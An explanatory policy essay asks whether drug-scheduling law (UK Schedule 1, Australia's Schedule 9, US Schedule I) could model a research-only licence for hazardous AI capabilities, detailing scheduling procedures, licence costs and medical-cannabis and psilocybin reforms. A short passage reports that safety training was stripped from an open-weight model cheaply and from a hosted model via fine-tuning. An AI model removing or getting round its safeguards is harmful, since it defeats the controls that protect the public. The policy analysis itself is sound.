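# A Research-Only Licence for the Most Hazardous AI Capabilities, Modelled on Schedule 1 Drug Controls

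## Drug schedules and restricted access to AI

A research-only tier is a legal category of things that people may hold or use only under a licence, for approved research or similar special purposes. Drug law has used such tiers since the early 1970s. Britain's is Schedule 1, the strictest of its five lists of controlled drugs. It includes LSD, MDMA (ecstasy) and psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms. British doctors may not prescribe any of these three, although they may prescribe heroin. Anyone studying them needs a licence from the Home Office, the interior ministry. Australia's Schedule 9 and the United States' Schedule I are comparable lists.

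Some AI models now have capabilities that could help cause mass harm, such as attacking computer networks or designing pathogens. Developers usually try to keep the public from using these capabilities, but give some selected outsiders access. Under a research-only tier for AI, the law would govern who gets that access. Whether this would work depends on what the Schedule 1 drug rules do in practice and how closely an AI model resembles a drug.

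### What a drug schedule does

Britain's *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971* makes it unlawful to import, export, produce, supply or possess a controlled drug unless an exception applies. The Home Secretary makes the exceptions by regulation, but the largest is mandatory for most drugs. Section 7(3) requires the minister to let doctors, dentists and vets prescribe and supply these drugs in their work, pharmacists dispense them, and all of these people possess what they need for that work.

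The exceptions are in *The Misuse of Drugs Regulations 2001*, which sort drugs into five schedules. A drug's schedule determines who may make, hold, supply and prescribe it, and what records they must keep. The rules are strictest in Schedule 1 and lightest in Schedule 5, and anyone may possess most Schedule 5 preparations. The Regulations' general permissions to produce, supply and administer drugs cover only Schedules 2 to 5, so, with a few narrow exceptions, a person who wants to handle a Schedule 1 drug must apply for an individual licence.

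Classes A, B and C cover the same drugs but form a separate system, which sets the maximum penalties for dealing with them unlawfully. The maximum is life imprisonment for supplying a Class A drug and seven years for possessing one, against 14 years and five years for Class B, according to the law firm BCL Solicitors in Chambers' *Medical Cannabis & Psychedelic Medicines 2026* (2026). A drug's class does not affect whether a doctor may prescribe it. Heroin is in Class A, yet doctors can prescribe it because it is in Schedule 2. Cannabis is in Class B, but outside certain medicinal products it is in Schedule 1, so it is harder to study than heroin despite carrying lighter penalties. The government's *Controlled drugs list* (2016) therefore gives each drug's class and schedule separately.

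The schedules control access to drugs and do not rank them by how dangerous they are. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), the expert body that ministers must consult, explains in *Consideration of barriers to research part 2* (2023) that scheduling regulates availability according to "medicinal value and perceived risk of misuse". A Schedule 1 drug has no approved therapeutic use at present, but according to the ACMD, that does not make it any more harmful than a Schedule 2 drug.

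An AI tier modelled on the British drug schedules would classify capabilities both by how destructive they are and by whether they have an accepted use, meaning one that the responsible authority recognises as legitimate. Other provisions would set the penalties for misuse.

### The strictest category in three countries

In Britain, the Home Secretary can place a drug in the research-only tier by designating it by order under section 7(4) of the Act. The minister must first consult the ACMD and believe that the public interest requires the designation. Designation removes the duty to allow medical use of the drug. *The Misuse of Drugs (Designation) (England, Wales and Scotland) Order 2015* (2015) lists the designated drugs, and ministers have amended it several times.

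The Australian definition comes from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Therapeutic Goods (Poisons Standard—June 2025) Instrument 2025* (2025), which covers poisons of every kind, from pharmacy medicines to agricultural chemicals. The American definition is in the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which govinfo, the US government's publishing service, reproduces as *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 812*.

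| Category | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (UK) | Production, supply and possession are "unlawful except for purposes of research or other special purposes" | *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971*, section 7(4) |
| Schedule 9 (Australia) | The law should prohibit the substance except "for medical or scientific research, or for analytical, teaching or training purposes", with the approval of health authorities | Department of Health, Disability and Ageing |
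| Schedule I (US) | The drug has "a high potential for abuse", "no currently accepted medical use in treatment in the United States" and "a lack of accepted safety for use" under medical supervision | govinfo |

The three texts restrict roughly the same conduct but define the category differently. The British wording names the permitted purposes and otherwise relies on a minister's view of the public interest. It does not mention medical value, a criterion that comes from practice. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Psilocybin* (2025), the Home Office minister Sarah Jones told Parliament that drugs "typically" go into Schedule 1 when they have no established medical use in the UK. The British Pharmacological Society and Academy of Medical Sciences' *Briefing* (2023) similarly describes the list as one of substances "thought to have no medicinal value" and with a high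 probability of abuse.

Australia's wording also names purposes, and it names more of them. Its reader's guide adds that research includes clinical trials. The schedules are recommendations that the states and territories put into force through their own laws, so the exact rule can vary across the country. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing warns against reading the schedules as a scale of toxicity, because scheduling also depends on the need for a substance and the purpose of its use. Schedule 9 is for substances that people may misuse but that researchers and teachers may still need. A separate list, Schedule 10, is for substances so dangerous that the law should prohibit their supply and use for the purposes named in each entry.

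The American definition of Schedule I consists of three findings about the drug and names no permitted purpose. Researchers get permission separately, from the Drug Enforcement Administration. The first finding, a high potential for abuse, does little to distinguish Schedule I, because Schedule II, which contains cocaine and fentanyl, requires it in the same words. The clearest difference between the two lists is accepted medical use, which Schedule I drugs lack. Whether a use counts as accepted depends on who decides. Heroin has no accepted medical use in the United States and is in Schedule I there, but British doctors prescribe it.

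### Article 7 of the 1971 Convention

The three national categories share a treaty framework, the UN Convention on Psychotropic Substances, which governments signed in Vienna on 21 February 1971. The Convention has four schedules of its own. Article 7, in the text printed as the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1993), sets out what a member state must do about the drugs in the first of them:

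- prohibit all use except for "scientific and very limited medical purposes" by authorised people, in institutions that the government controls or has specifically approved
- require a special licence or prior authorisation for manufacture, trade, distribution and possession
- supervise these activities closely
- limit the amount that an authorised person receives to what the authorised purpose needs
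- require users to record what they acquire and how they use it, and to keep the records for at least two years after the last entry
- prohibit imports and exports unless both parties are government agencies or have specific authorisation.

Under Article 9, individual patients normally get drugs in the other three schedules through a doctor's prescription. Article 7 has no prescription route, but it allows "very limited" medical use, so it is slightly looser than the phrase "research-only" suggests.

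Not all of these national laws came from the Convention. Congress passed the American statute in October 1970, four months before the signing in Vienna, and the Convention took effect in the United States only in July 1980. Australia's Parliament approved ratification in an Act, *Psychotropic Substances No. 87* (1976). Britain passed its own Act three months after the signing but did not ratify until 1986. The British Act and Regulations are now in line with commitments under this Convention and two other drug treaties, according to the WTO's *The Misuse of Drugs Regulations 2001* (2001), an entry in a database on import licensing. The treaty is therefore better understood as a shared minimum standard than as the origin of these laws. A country that wanted to abandon its research-only tier for LSD or psilocybin would have to deal with its treaty obligations as well as its own legislation.

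The drafters knew that strict control could interfere with science. The Convention's preamble calls medical and scientific use of the drugs indispensable and says that their availability for these purposes "should not be unduly restricted".

### How people get access to an AI model

An AI model of the kind discussed here consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Training gives a model many abilities at once, and some of them may be hazardous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help cause mass harm. These are usually hard to separate from the useful ones. For example, a model that can help a program's owner find and repair a flaw can generally find the same flaw for an intruder.

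Developers therefore add safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter what users ask and what the model produces, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. These safeguards block access to a hazardous capability but leave it in the weights. An unguarded model is a version with some or all of the safeguards removed.

How well safeguards hold depends on how the developer releases the model. A company can keep the weights and run the model on computers it controls, so that users send in requests and receive only the answers. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that this lets the company monitor how people use the model, limit the rate of use, cut off a customer, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. If the company instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, making it an open-weight model, it loses all of these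 powers over the downloaded copies. Safeguards can also be cheap to remove from such a copy. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Other researchers have stripped protections from a hosted model through the service that lets customers adapt it, but the provider of a hosted model can detect the attempt and revoke the altered version.

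Some people have good reasons to want fewer safeguards. A security team may need to know whether a model can break into the team's network, and an evaluator cannot measure a dangerous ability that safeguards block. Several AI companies run trusted access programmes for such users, vetting applicants and giving those they approve a more capable or less guarded model. These programmes somewhat resemble drug licensing, in that permission depends on who the applicant is and what the work is for. However, the company writes the rules and can change them when it likes.

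### The question for AI

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have proposed copying Schedule 1, or its Australian or American counterpart, for AI, though some proposals for licensing and tiered access come fairly close. Toh and Jain would divide AI systems into three tiers. The lowest tier, for learning, would be open to everyone, and the weights of its systems could be public. The middle tier, for research and development, would require registration and identity checks that grow stricter as capability rises. The top tier, for the most capable systems, would be open only to vetted organisations. Every use would be recorded, and the public could not download the weights. Independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes, rather than the developers, would assign systems to tiers.

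Toh and Jain's tiers resemble drug schedules, but they intend the top tier for working uses in defence, aviation, finance and critical infrastructure as well as for research. That is closer to Schedule 2, where approved professionals use dangerous substances in their daily work under tight rules. Their scheme also classifies whole systems, placing each in the highest tier indicated by any one of its capability, autonomy, field of use or declared purpose. A drug schedule lists particular substances and can treat one form of a substance differently from another. An AI tier on that pattern might restrict the version of a model without safeguards and leave the version with them on general sale.

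A research-only tier may not be the right way to govern the most hazardous AI capabilities. Schedule 1 rests on a judgement that a drug has no established use outside research, and that is not obviously true of the ability to find security flaws or to model a virus. It is also unclear who would hold the licence. A drug licence goes to an applicant who does not yet lawfully have the drug, whereas the developer of an AI model has the hazardous capability as soon as training produces it, possibly before anyone has tested for it. The licence holder might be that developer, the laboratory or university that wants to use the model, the individual researcher, or all three under separate permissions.

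## How a drug enters and leaves the research-only tier

In Britain, the United States and Australia, an official usually decides whether a drug goes into the research-only tier, after taking expert advice. The three countries' laws differ in what the official must consider and in how far the advice is binding.

### Entry in Britain

A drug reaches Schedule 1 in two steps. Ministers first make an order, which Parliament must approve, bringing the drug under the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971* and placing it in Class A, B or C. They then choose its schedule by regulation. They must consult the ACMD at each step.

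The decision to control a drug depends mainly on harm. Under the Act, the ACMD must consider drugs that people are misusing, or seem likely to misuse, with effects harmful enough to be a social problem. The choice of schedule depends on medicinal value and the risk of misuse, but the Act does not define medicinal value or set a standard of evidence for it. A drug clearly has medicinal value if it has passed clinical trials and gained a marketing authorisation, the regulator's permission to sell it as a medicine. Ministers can also accept weaker evidence, as they did for cannabis products in 2018.

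The ACMD's advice does not bind ministers. In 2023 the council advised against bringing nitrous oxide (laughing gas) under the Act, but ministers made it a Class C drug anyway. They put it in Schedule 5, which has the lightest rules, because hospitals, dentists and caterers use it every day.

### Entry in the United States

American law gives officials much more detailed instructions. *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes two routes into the schedules. Congress can list a drug by passing a law, or the Attorney General can list it by regulation, working with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The Attorney General generally leaves this to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

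Congress placed marijuana in Schedule I when it passed the Controlled Substances Act in 1970. Congress does not have to follow the Act's procedures or make the findings that the Act requires of the agencies, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026).

When the DEA wants to list a drug by the ordinary route, it asks HHS for a scientific and medical evaluation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, does the work. The Act sets out eight factors to consider:

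- the drug's actual or relative potential for abuse
- scientific evidence of its pharmacological effect
- the state of scientific knowledge about it
- its history and current pattern of abuse
- the scope, duration and significance of abuse
- the risk to public health
- its potential to cause psychological or physical dependence
- whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already under control.

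The agencies use these factors to decide whether to control the drug, and the Act's separate findings about abuse, medical use and safety to choose its schedule. The tests overlap because potential for abuse is both a factor and a finding. *Getting Back on Schedule*, a law review article, argues that inconsistent use of these tests has left scheduling open to political pressure.

"Accepted medical use" has caused the most argument, because the Act does not define it. From 1992 the DEA applied its own five-part test: the drug's chemistry had to be known and reproducible, its safety had to be adequately studied, its efficacy had to be tested in well-controlled studies, qualified experts had to accept it, and the scientific evidence had to be widely available.

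HHS used an easier test when it evaluated marijuana in 2023. It asked whether licensed practitioners had widespread experience with its medical use under state programmes, and whether credible scientific evidence supported at least one such use. The Justice Department's lawyers then rejected the DEA's reading of the law, as the blog Bureaucracy Times recounts in *A Public Hearing Got Stayed for a Year While Nobody Could Agree* (2026).

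Congress intended health officials to decide the scientific questions and drug-enforcement officials to decide the rest. Under the Justice Department's 2024 opinion, an HHS recommendation binds the DEA until the DEA opens formal rulemaking, and it still receives "significant deference" after that, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America Was Never Actually* (2026). If HHS recommends against controlling a drug, the DEA cannot list it through this process.

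Marks argues in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers* that this division has collapsed and that law enforcement officials have taken over powers Congress reserved for public health experts. The five-part test supports that view because it let a police agency define what counted as accepted medicine.

The recent listing of five sedatives, including etizolam, followed the usual sequence. In June 2025 HHS sent the DEA its evaluation and recommended Schedule I for all five. The DEA published its proposal in July and its rule the following March, in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official gazette. Doctors in Japan and Italy prescribe etizolam, but this did not count in its favour because only treatment in the United States is relevant under the Act.

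### The 2026 audit of American scheduling

In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on how the DEA and HHS make these decisions. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO reviewed 208 substances on which the DEA acted between 2020 and 2025. The DEA had to obtain an HHS evaluation for 95 of them and did so every time. It had published final decisions on 84 of those 95, and all 84 matched the HHS recommendation.

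These figures suggest that the DEA does not routinely overrule the health department (HHS), at least in recent years. They are weaker evidence on whether the decisions were right, because the DEA has to defer to HHS on scientific and medical questions and would often agree with it even if the evaluation were poor.

GAO mainly criticised both agencies for not writing down how they reach their decisions. The DEA had no policy assigning roles for any of its four scheduling procedures, and told GAO that the statute was clear and its scientists were well qualified. FDA staff learn the eight-factor analysis from one another, and officials there said a written policy might not suit evaluations that differ so much from drug to drug.

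The FDA has also never defined "potential for abuse", or said what makes it high. Officials told GAO that this is a difficulty when a drug does not closely resemble one already scheduled. Their example was xylazine, a veterinary sedative that dealers now mix into street drugs. The FDA took three years to send the DEA a recommendation on it, and the DEA had still not finished its own review by spring 2026.

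The xylazine case suggests that officials apply the American test largely by comparing each drug with earlier decisions. They can apply a vague phrase fairly consistently to a new opioid because they have already ruled on many others. A research-only tier for AI capabilities would have no earlier decisions to compare with, so it would need written criteria from the start.

### Entry in Australia

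The secretary of Australia's federal health department, or a delegate, decides which schedule a substance belongs in. The *Therapeutic Goods Act 1989* requires the decision-maker to consider the substance's risks and benefits, purposes, extent of use, toxicity, potential for abuse, dosage, labelling and packaging. An expert committee usually advises, and the public can comment. Under the official guidance, Schedule 9 is for substances with no established therapeutic value and a high risk of dependence or misuse.

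Anyone can apply to have a substance moved to another schedule, and the department must give reasons for its decision. American law also lets interested parties petition for a change. Britain has no comparable statutory procedure, so people who want a drug moved have to persuade ministers.

### Emergency listing and generic controls

The ordinary procedures are slow, and chemists can produce new drugs faster than officials can evaluate them. All three countries therefore have quicker methods.

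In Britain, the Home Secretary can make a temporary class drug order, which controls a new drug for up to 12 months while the ACMD studies it. The order makes it an offence to produce, import or supply the drug, but not simply to possess it. In the United States, the Attorney General can list a drug temporarily when this is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". For a temporary listing, the DEA considers only three of the eight factors: the pattern of abuse, its extent and the risk to public health. The order lasts two years, can be extended by one more, and always places the drug in Schedule I. A drug can therefore enter the American research-only tier before anyone has fully assessed whether it has a medical use.

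Emergency orders can also last much longer than planned. In February 2018 the DEA issued a two-year order covering substances related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid. This chemical family has up to 24 million possible members, far too many for the agencies to evaluate one at a time. Congress repeatedly extended the order, keeping it in force for seven years (Bureaucracy Times, *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years and an Act*, 2026), and made the listing permanent by statute in July 2025.

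The fentanyl order is a generic control, which lists a whole chemical family by its structure. The definition describes a core molecule, the positions on it where other groups of atoms can attach, and which kinds of group count. Any compound that fits is controlled, even if nobody has ever made it. Britain has used generic controls since the 1970s, and in January 2025 it applied one to the nitazenes, a family of very strong synthetic opioids.

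Generic controls stop a manufacturer from escaping the law by changing a few atoms, but they can also cover harmless compounds. Britain's 2016 definition of synthetic cannabinoids caught many substances that do not act like cannabis, and ministers narrowed it in 2019. A generic control also weakens the claim that everything in the tier lacks medical value, because nobody has checked whether most compounds in a large family have any.

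Another approach is to define a substance by its effect. Britain's *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* covers any substance capable of producing a psychoactive effect, with exemptions for medicines and some other products. According to Chambers, Parliament passed it to deal with "legal highs", drugs that imitated controlled ones but did not match the chemical definitions. This law is harder to evade, but it needs exemptions to keep ordinary products lawful, and courts may have to decide whether a product is exempt. In 2017 the Court of Appeal held that a product can be a medicine for one purpose and not for another.

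### Danger and lack of use

Heroin, which doctors call diamorphine, is highly addictive and can stop a person's breathing. It is in Britain's Schedule 2 because doctors use it, mainly for severe pain and in end-of-life care. Doctors with a special licence can also prescribe it to people addicted to it. LSD rarely kills by overdose and causes little physical dependence, but no established treatment uses it, so it is in Schedule 1.

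Heroin is in the research-only tier in Australia and the United States but not in Britain, where doctors kept using it as a medicine after the other two countries stopped. The compound and its risk of overdose are the same everywhere.

Australia's Schedule 10 lists substances too dangerous to supply for particular purposes. An entry can ban one use of a common material without banning the others. Coal tar, for example, is listed for cosmetic use. Schedule 10 lacks Schedule 9's general exception for approved research and teaching because its purpose is to keep harmful products away from consumers.

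A dangerous drug with a recognised use usually goes into Schedule 2, so Britain's Schedule 1 is a poor model for a list of the most dangerous things in general. A law that put AI capabilities in a research-only tier solely because they are dangerous would apply a different test from British drug law.

### The circularity objection

Critics of the research-only tier say its test is circular. A drug stays in the tier because it has no accepted medical use. To gain one, it normally needs evidence from clinical trials, which the tier makes slower and more expensive. A drug that would work may therefore stay in the tier because nobody has done the research.

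How serious this is depends on how much evidence the authority demands. The DEA's five-part test required well-controlled studies of effectiveness, which are among the hardest to run on a Schedule I drug. The test HHS used in 2023 also counted doctors' experience with patients, but doctors can gain that experience only where some other law lets them use the drug.

Defenders of the tier can reply that research remains legal under licence and has led to the approval of some drugs. Sativex, a cannabis extract for muscle stiffness in multiple sclerosis, won its British marketing authorisation in 2010 while it was still in Schedule 1. Ministers moved it to Schedule 4 in 2013. The FDA approved Epidiolex, a purified cannabis compound for severe epilepsy, in June 2018 while it was in the American Schedule I, and the DEA moved it to Schedule V three months later. Chambers writes that Britain hosts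 some of the world's most advanced psychedelic research under what may be the developed world's most restrictive licensing regime.

These cases show that a drug can leave the tier through ordinary trials. However, Sativex and Epidiolex were commercial products from the same company, which could expect to recover its costs from sales. A university team studying an old compound that nobody can patent has the same licensing burden without that expectation. The objection is wrong if it means that research cannot happen, but licensing could still plausibly affect which research happens and how quickly.

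The problem can arise at entry. In September 2026, for example, the DEA proposed putting five psychedelic tryptamines in Schedule I, on HHS's recommendation. One of them, 4-OH-DiPT, is the active compound in luvesilocin, an experimental treatment for postpartum depression, according to Psychedelics Today's *Weekly Psychedelic Policy Briefing* (2026). In February the FDA had given luvesilocin its Breakthrough Therapy designation, which speeds the development of promising drugs. Less than two months later, HHS recommended Schedule I for 4-OH-DiPT.

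The two decisions are consistent with the law. The FDA says that a Breakthrough designation is not a finding that a drug is safe or effective, and promise alone does not give a drug an accepted medical use. The proposal leaves unclear whether listing 4-OH-DiPT would cover luvesilocin, which the body converts into 4-OH-DiPT. If the rule takes effect, scientists already registered to study another Schedule I drug could continue their work on these compounds, provided they apply within 90 days. Others would have to stop until the DEA registers them.

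### Three partial exits

In three recent cases, a government has moved particular products or uses of a well-known drug out of the research-only tier for medical use, while keeping all other forms and uses of the drug in that tier.

| | Britain, 2018 | Australia, 2023 | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What left the tier | Cannabis-based products for medicinal use in humans | Psilocybin for treatment-resistant depression; MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder | Marijuana in FDA-approved products or under a state medical licence |
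| New schedule | Schedule 2 | Schedule 8, for controlled drugs | Schedule III |
| Who controls patients' access | Specialist doctors | Authorised psychiatrists | Prescribers for approved products; medical certifiers and state-licensed suppliers for the rest |
| What stayed | Other cannabis | Other uses of both drugs, apart from approved research and similar purposes | Unlicensed bulk marijuana and synthetically derived THC |

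In Britain, public pressure came from the families of two boys with severe epilepsy. Chambers describes how the Home Office refused a licence application for Alfie Dingley, whose family had obtained cannabis oil in the Netherlands and seen him improve dramatically. Later in 2018, officials at Heathrow confiscated the oil Charlotte Caldwell was bringing home for her son Billy, and he went into hospital with serious seizures.

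The government then ordered a two-part review. The Chief Medical Officer for England found conclusive evidence that cannabis-based medicines helped with certain conditions, including chronic pain, nausea from chemotherapy and muscle stiffness in multiple sclerosis. The ACMD then advised on scheduling. The change took effect in November, less than five months after ministers announced the review. Much of the medical evidence had existed for some time, so the boys' cases explain the speed better.

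Under the new rules, a permitted product must contain cannabis or certain related substances, be made for medicinal use in humans, and be a medicine or an ingredient of one. Only a doctor on the General Medical Council's specialist register, or another prescriber acting under that doctor's direction, can start a patient on an unlicensed product. A family doctor can continue the prescription. Smoking remains unlawful except for licensed research.

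Most of these products still have no marketing authorisation, because ministers accepted that the category had medical value without requiring proof for each product. The change has had limited effect because the National Health Service seldom pays for medicines with so little evidence, and most patients get their prescriptions privately. Cannabis and related medicines now appear in Schedules 1, 2, 4 and 5, depending on the product.

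**Australia.** The charity Mind Medicine Australia applied to move psilocybin and MDMA out of Schedule 9 for use in psychotherapy. The medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), rejected the first attempt in December 2021, after an expert panel had reviewed the trials. It accepted a narrower change in February 2023, which took effect that July. It cited the lack of options for patients whose illness had not responded to treatment, and evidence that the drugs could be used safely in a controlled medical setting. The TGA had not approved any product containing either drug, and still required close supervision because patients are vulnerable during the therapy.

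The TGA gives permission to individual psychiatrists. A psychiatrist must set out a treatment plan, get approval from a human research ethics committee, and then apply to the TGA to become an authorised prescriber of a named drug for a named condition. Once authorised, the psychiatrist can treat suitable patients without seeking approval for each one, but must report to the TGA how many have received the drug. Both drugs remain in Schedule 9 for other purposes, so a psychiatrist who wanted to use MDMA to treat depression would need some other permission, such as approval for a clinical trial.

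This resembles how some AI companies give vetted users access to less guarded models, except that the Australian regulator, not the manufacturer, decides who qualifies. The FDA, another careful regulator, judged similar evidence differently. In August 2024 it declined to approve MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder and asked the company for another large trial.

The US federal government moved last and in the most complicated way. President Biden asked for a review of marijuana's status in October 2022, and HHS recommended moving it to Schedule III in August 2023. The Justice Department proposed doing so for marijuana generally in May 2024, but the hearing stalled. *Legal Consequences of Rescheduling Marijuana* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports that President Trump ordered the Attorney General in December 2025 to complete the rescheduling quickly.

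By then nearly all the states permitted some medical use of cannabis, and 24 had lifted certain criminal penalties for recreational use. Federal law still prohibited both. The practical experience that HHS relied on in 2023 therefore came largely from use that broke federal law, under state programmes that Congress had barred the Justice Department from spending money to obstruct. Marijuana escaped the circularity problem partly because states had allowed its use without federal approval.

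On 23 April 2026 the Acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, moved some medical marijuana to Schedule III with immediate effect. He bypassed the ordinary procedure by using a power in the Controlled Substances Act that lets the Attorney General schedule a drug as international treaties require, without making the usual findings. That power exists to make the country keep drugs under control, but Blanche used it to relax control more quickly. The Justice Department had already concluded that Schedule III, with some added controls on trade, would satisfy the treaties, and Blanche chose that schedule because it came closest to HHS's recommendation.

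The order relies heavily on the states. Businesses with a state medical licence can apply for DEA registration through a faster process, and patients can use a state-recognised medical certificate instead of a prescription. Researchers can obtain marijuana from state-licensed suppliers without federal liability. The Congressional Research Service notes that the businesses may still be breaking another federal law, because the FDA has not approved marijuana itself as a medicine. In May, opponents asked a federal appeals court to review the order.

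The wider proposal to move all marijuana to Schedule III has continued separately. On 29 September the judge in charge of the DEA's hearing on the proposal paused the hearing to decide whether to admit the GAO audit as evidence. The three parties who requested the pause all oppose the move, and the audit makes no finding about cannabis (Hasse, *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*, 2026). The audit may still help the opponents, because FDA officials had told GAO that they never meant their two-part test for marijuana to become the general standard (The Drug Report, *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report*, 2026). The DEA maintained in late October that the audit did not weaken its proposal (Marijuana Moment, *DEA Says Trump's Marijuana Rescheduling Move Isn't Weakened By Federal Watchdog Report*, 2026).

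## What the drug licence requires and what it costs research

A drug can stay in the research-only tier for decades, and scientists need official permission to study it while it is there. The Home Office publishes its fees and its instructions to applicants, so a reader can follow a British application from start to finish. Suppose a university team wants to give psilocybin to patients with depression.

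### Applying for a British licence

The team begins by registering on the Home Office's online system. Officials use the registration to judge whether the proposal could succeed, and they open the application form only to teams that pass. According to the Home Office's *Controlled substance domestic application and case processing guidance* (2025), the team must then explain:

- which drugs it wants to hold, what it will do with them and why
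- who will be in charge of the drugs, their security and compliance with the rules
- who will supply the drugs, and who else will receive them
- how it will protect the premises
- what records it will keep
- how it will destroy any leftover drugs.

Because this team will give the drug to people, it must also send its research protocol, its ethics approval and, where the law requires one, an authorisation from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and name everyone who will administer the psilocybin. In 2023 academics told the ACMD that they did not know whether to seek the Home Office licence before or after these other approvals. Under the current guidance, applicants should send these approvals with the application but should not wait for every other regulator to decide, although the Home Office may withhold a licence until they do.

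Each person named on the application needs an enhanced criminal record check from the Disclosure and Barring Service that is no more than three years old. The Home Office normally accepts only checks made through one contractor. A doctor can use a certificate obtained for hospital work only if they subscribe to the service that keeps it up to date. Applications are most often withdrawn because these checks are unfinished.

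Home Office officials then inspect every first-time applicant and every new site before they issue a licence. *Controlled drugs*, the Home Office's guide to domestic licences, tells applicants to allow up to 16 weeks from a complete application for a call to arrange the visit. The visit takes between an hour and a working day. A compliance officer looks at the drug storage, the keys and the records, and asks staff to demonstrate how they will handle the drug. The officer can ask for changes, such as a new written procedure, before the Home Office will consider issuing the licence.

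A senior official approves the decision. If the Home Office refuses, the team has 30 days to respond but no right of appeal. It can then only seek judicial review, in which a court considers whether the decision was lawful.

### What the licence covers and what it costs

The Home Office licenses an organisation at a particular address for one year, and the licence specifies the schedules and activities it covers. The organisation cannot use it in another building or extend it to a subcontractor, and a company that changes its name without first amending its licence is no longer covered. Large universities can need several licences. At Edinburgh, for example, each school that needs one applies separately, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Misuse of Drugs Act*.

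A new licence to possess controlled drugs costs £3,133 and one to supply them costs £3,655, according to the Home Office's *Controlled drugs and precursor chemicals*. Renewal costs £326 if officials do not need to visit and £1,371 if they do. Over three years, a team that only needed to possess psilocybin would pay between £3,785 and £5,875 for a new licence and two renewals. If a trial ran at three hospitals and each needed its own licence, the total would triple.

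Licences were free until 2010, when the Home Office's *Impact Assessment of re-introduction of charges for drugs licences* (2010) set out the case for charging. The Home Office recorded that respondents to the consultation worried about the effect on universities, museums and users of small amounts. The renewal fees it set in regulations that October are the same as today's, so inflation has reduced their real cost.

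The team must keep its psilocybin in secure storage. The Misuse of Drugs (Safe Custody) Regulations 1973 set specifications for safes, cabinets and rooms. The team must also keep a register of what it obtains and supplies. Staff make each entry on the day of the transaction or the next day, and correct mistakes with a dated note instead of crossing them out.

To renew the licence, the team sends photographs of the safe, open and closed, and of the latest page of the register. The Home Office aims to decide renewals within eight to ten weeks if it does not need to visit, but it has not always managed this. It says on its website that it is prioritising paper-based applications submitted before 15 September 2025, and officials have stopped answering enquiries about their progress. A licence holder who applied on time can keep working while waiting for a decision.

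Few British suppliers are willing to make Schedule 1 drugs, so the team may have to buy its psilocybin abroad, which also requires an import licence. The Home Office's *Controlled drugs*, a separate guide for importers and exporters, lists a £24 fee and a normal processing time of ten working days. The team cannot apply until it has its domestic licence, and it must first give officials details of the foreign supplier and the product.

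An import licence covers a single shipment of up to the licensed amount. It lasts three months, and if the shipment is delayed beyond that, the team has to apply again. Researchers told the ACMD that three months was too short to organise a shipment and its paperwork in two countries.

### The same team with a Schedule 2 drug

The team would have much less to do if it studied ketamine instead. Ketamine is an anaesthetic that psychiatrists also study as a treatment for depression. People misuse it, and it is a Class B drug, but it is in Schedule 2 because it has an established medical use. University and hospital laboratories can possess and supply Schedule 2 drugs for research without a domestic licence.

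| Requirement for a university trial | Psilocybin (Schedule 1) | Ketamine (Schedule 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office licence to possess or supply | Yes | No |
| Home Office licence to give the drug to participants | Yes | No |
| Home Office licence to produce | Yes | Yes |
| Home Office licence to import | Yes | Yes |
| Secure storage and a register | Yes | Yes |
| Ethics approval and, where applicable, MHRA authorisation | Yes | Yes |

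The Home Office's *Government response to the ACMD's report on barriers to research* (2025) explains that the exemption for Schedule 2 drugs belongs to the person in charge of the laboratory. The laboratory must conduct scientific education or research and be attached to a university, a qualifying hospital or another institution that the minister has approved. The law therefore relies on the institution to supervise its own staff. Drug companies have no such exemption, so they need a domestic licence for drugs in any of the five schedules.

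Trials of ketamine and of Schedule 1 drugs both require locked storage, record-keeping and ethical review. For a university, Schedule 1, the research-only tier, mainly adds the need to get prior permission from the Home Office, which involves checks, inspection, fees and waiting.

### Why a doctor's registration is not enough

A psychiatrist on the team could prescribe ketamine without a special licence, but doctors have little more authority than anyone else over Schedule 1 drugs. Even a university already licensed to possess and supply psilocybin needs another licence to administer it in a clinical trial, after the MHRA and the ethics committee have approved the trial.

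Patients cannot get a licence either. Quigley and Hatherall's *Post-trial Psilocybin Access* describes the case of EB, a woman with anorexia who took part in a psilocybin trial in 2022. She had tried several other treatments without success and found that psilocybin helped, but when the trial ended she had no lawful way to keep taking it. The regulations allow people to apply for licences, but current Home Office policy does not permit applications by individuals. EB wanted to apply anyway, at an estimated cost of £40,000, and asked for legal aid, which was refused. In February 2026 the High Court quashed the refusal, but it did not decide whether she should have psilocybin.

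Britain licenses individual doctors for one purpose, treating addiction with diamorphine (heroin), cocaine or dipipanone (a strong opioid painkiller). Any doctor may prescribe these drugs without this licence for pain caused by illness or injury. The drugs stay in Schedule 2, and the extra control applies only to their use in treating addiction.

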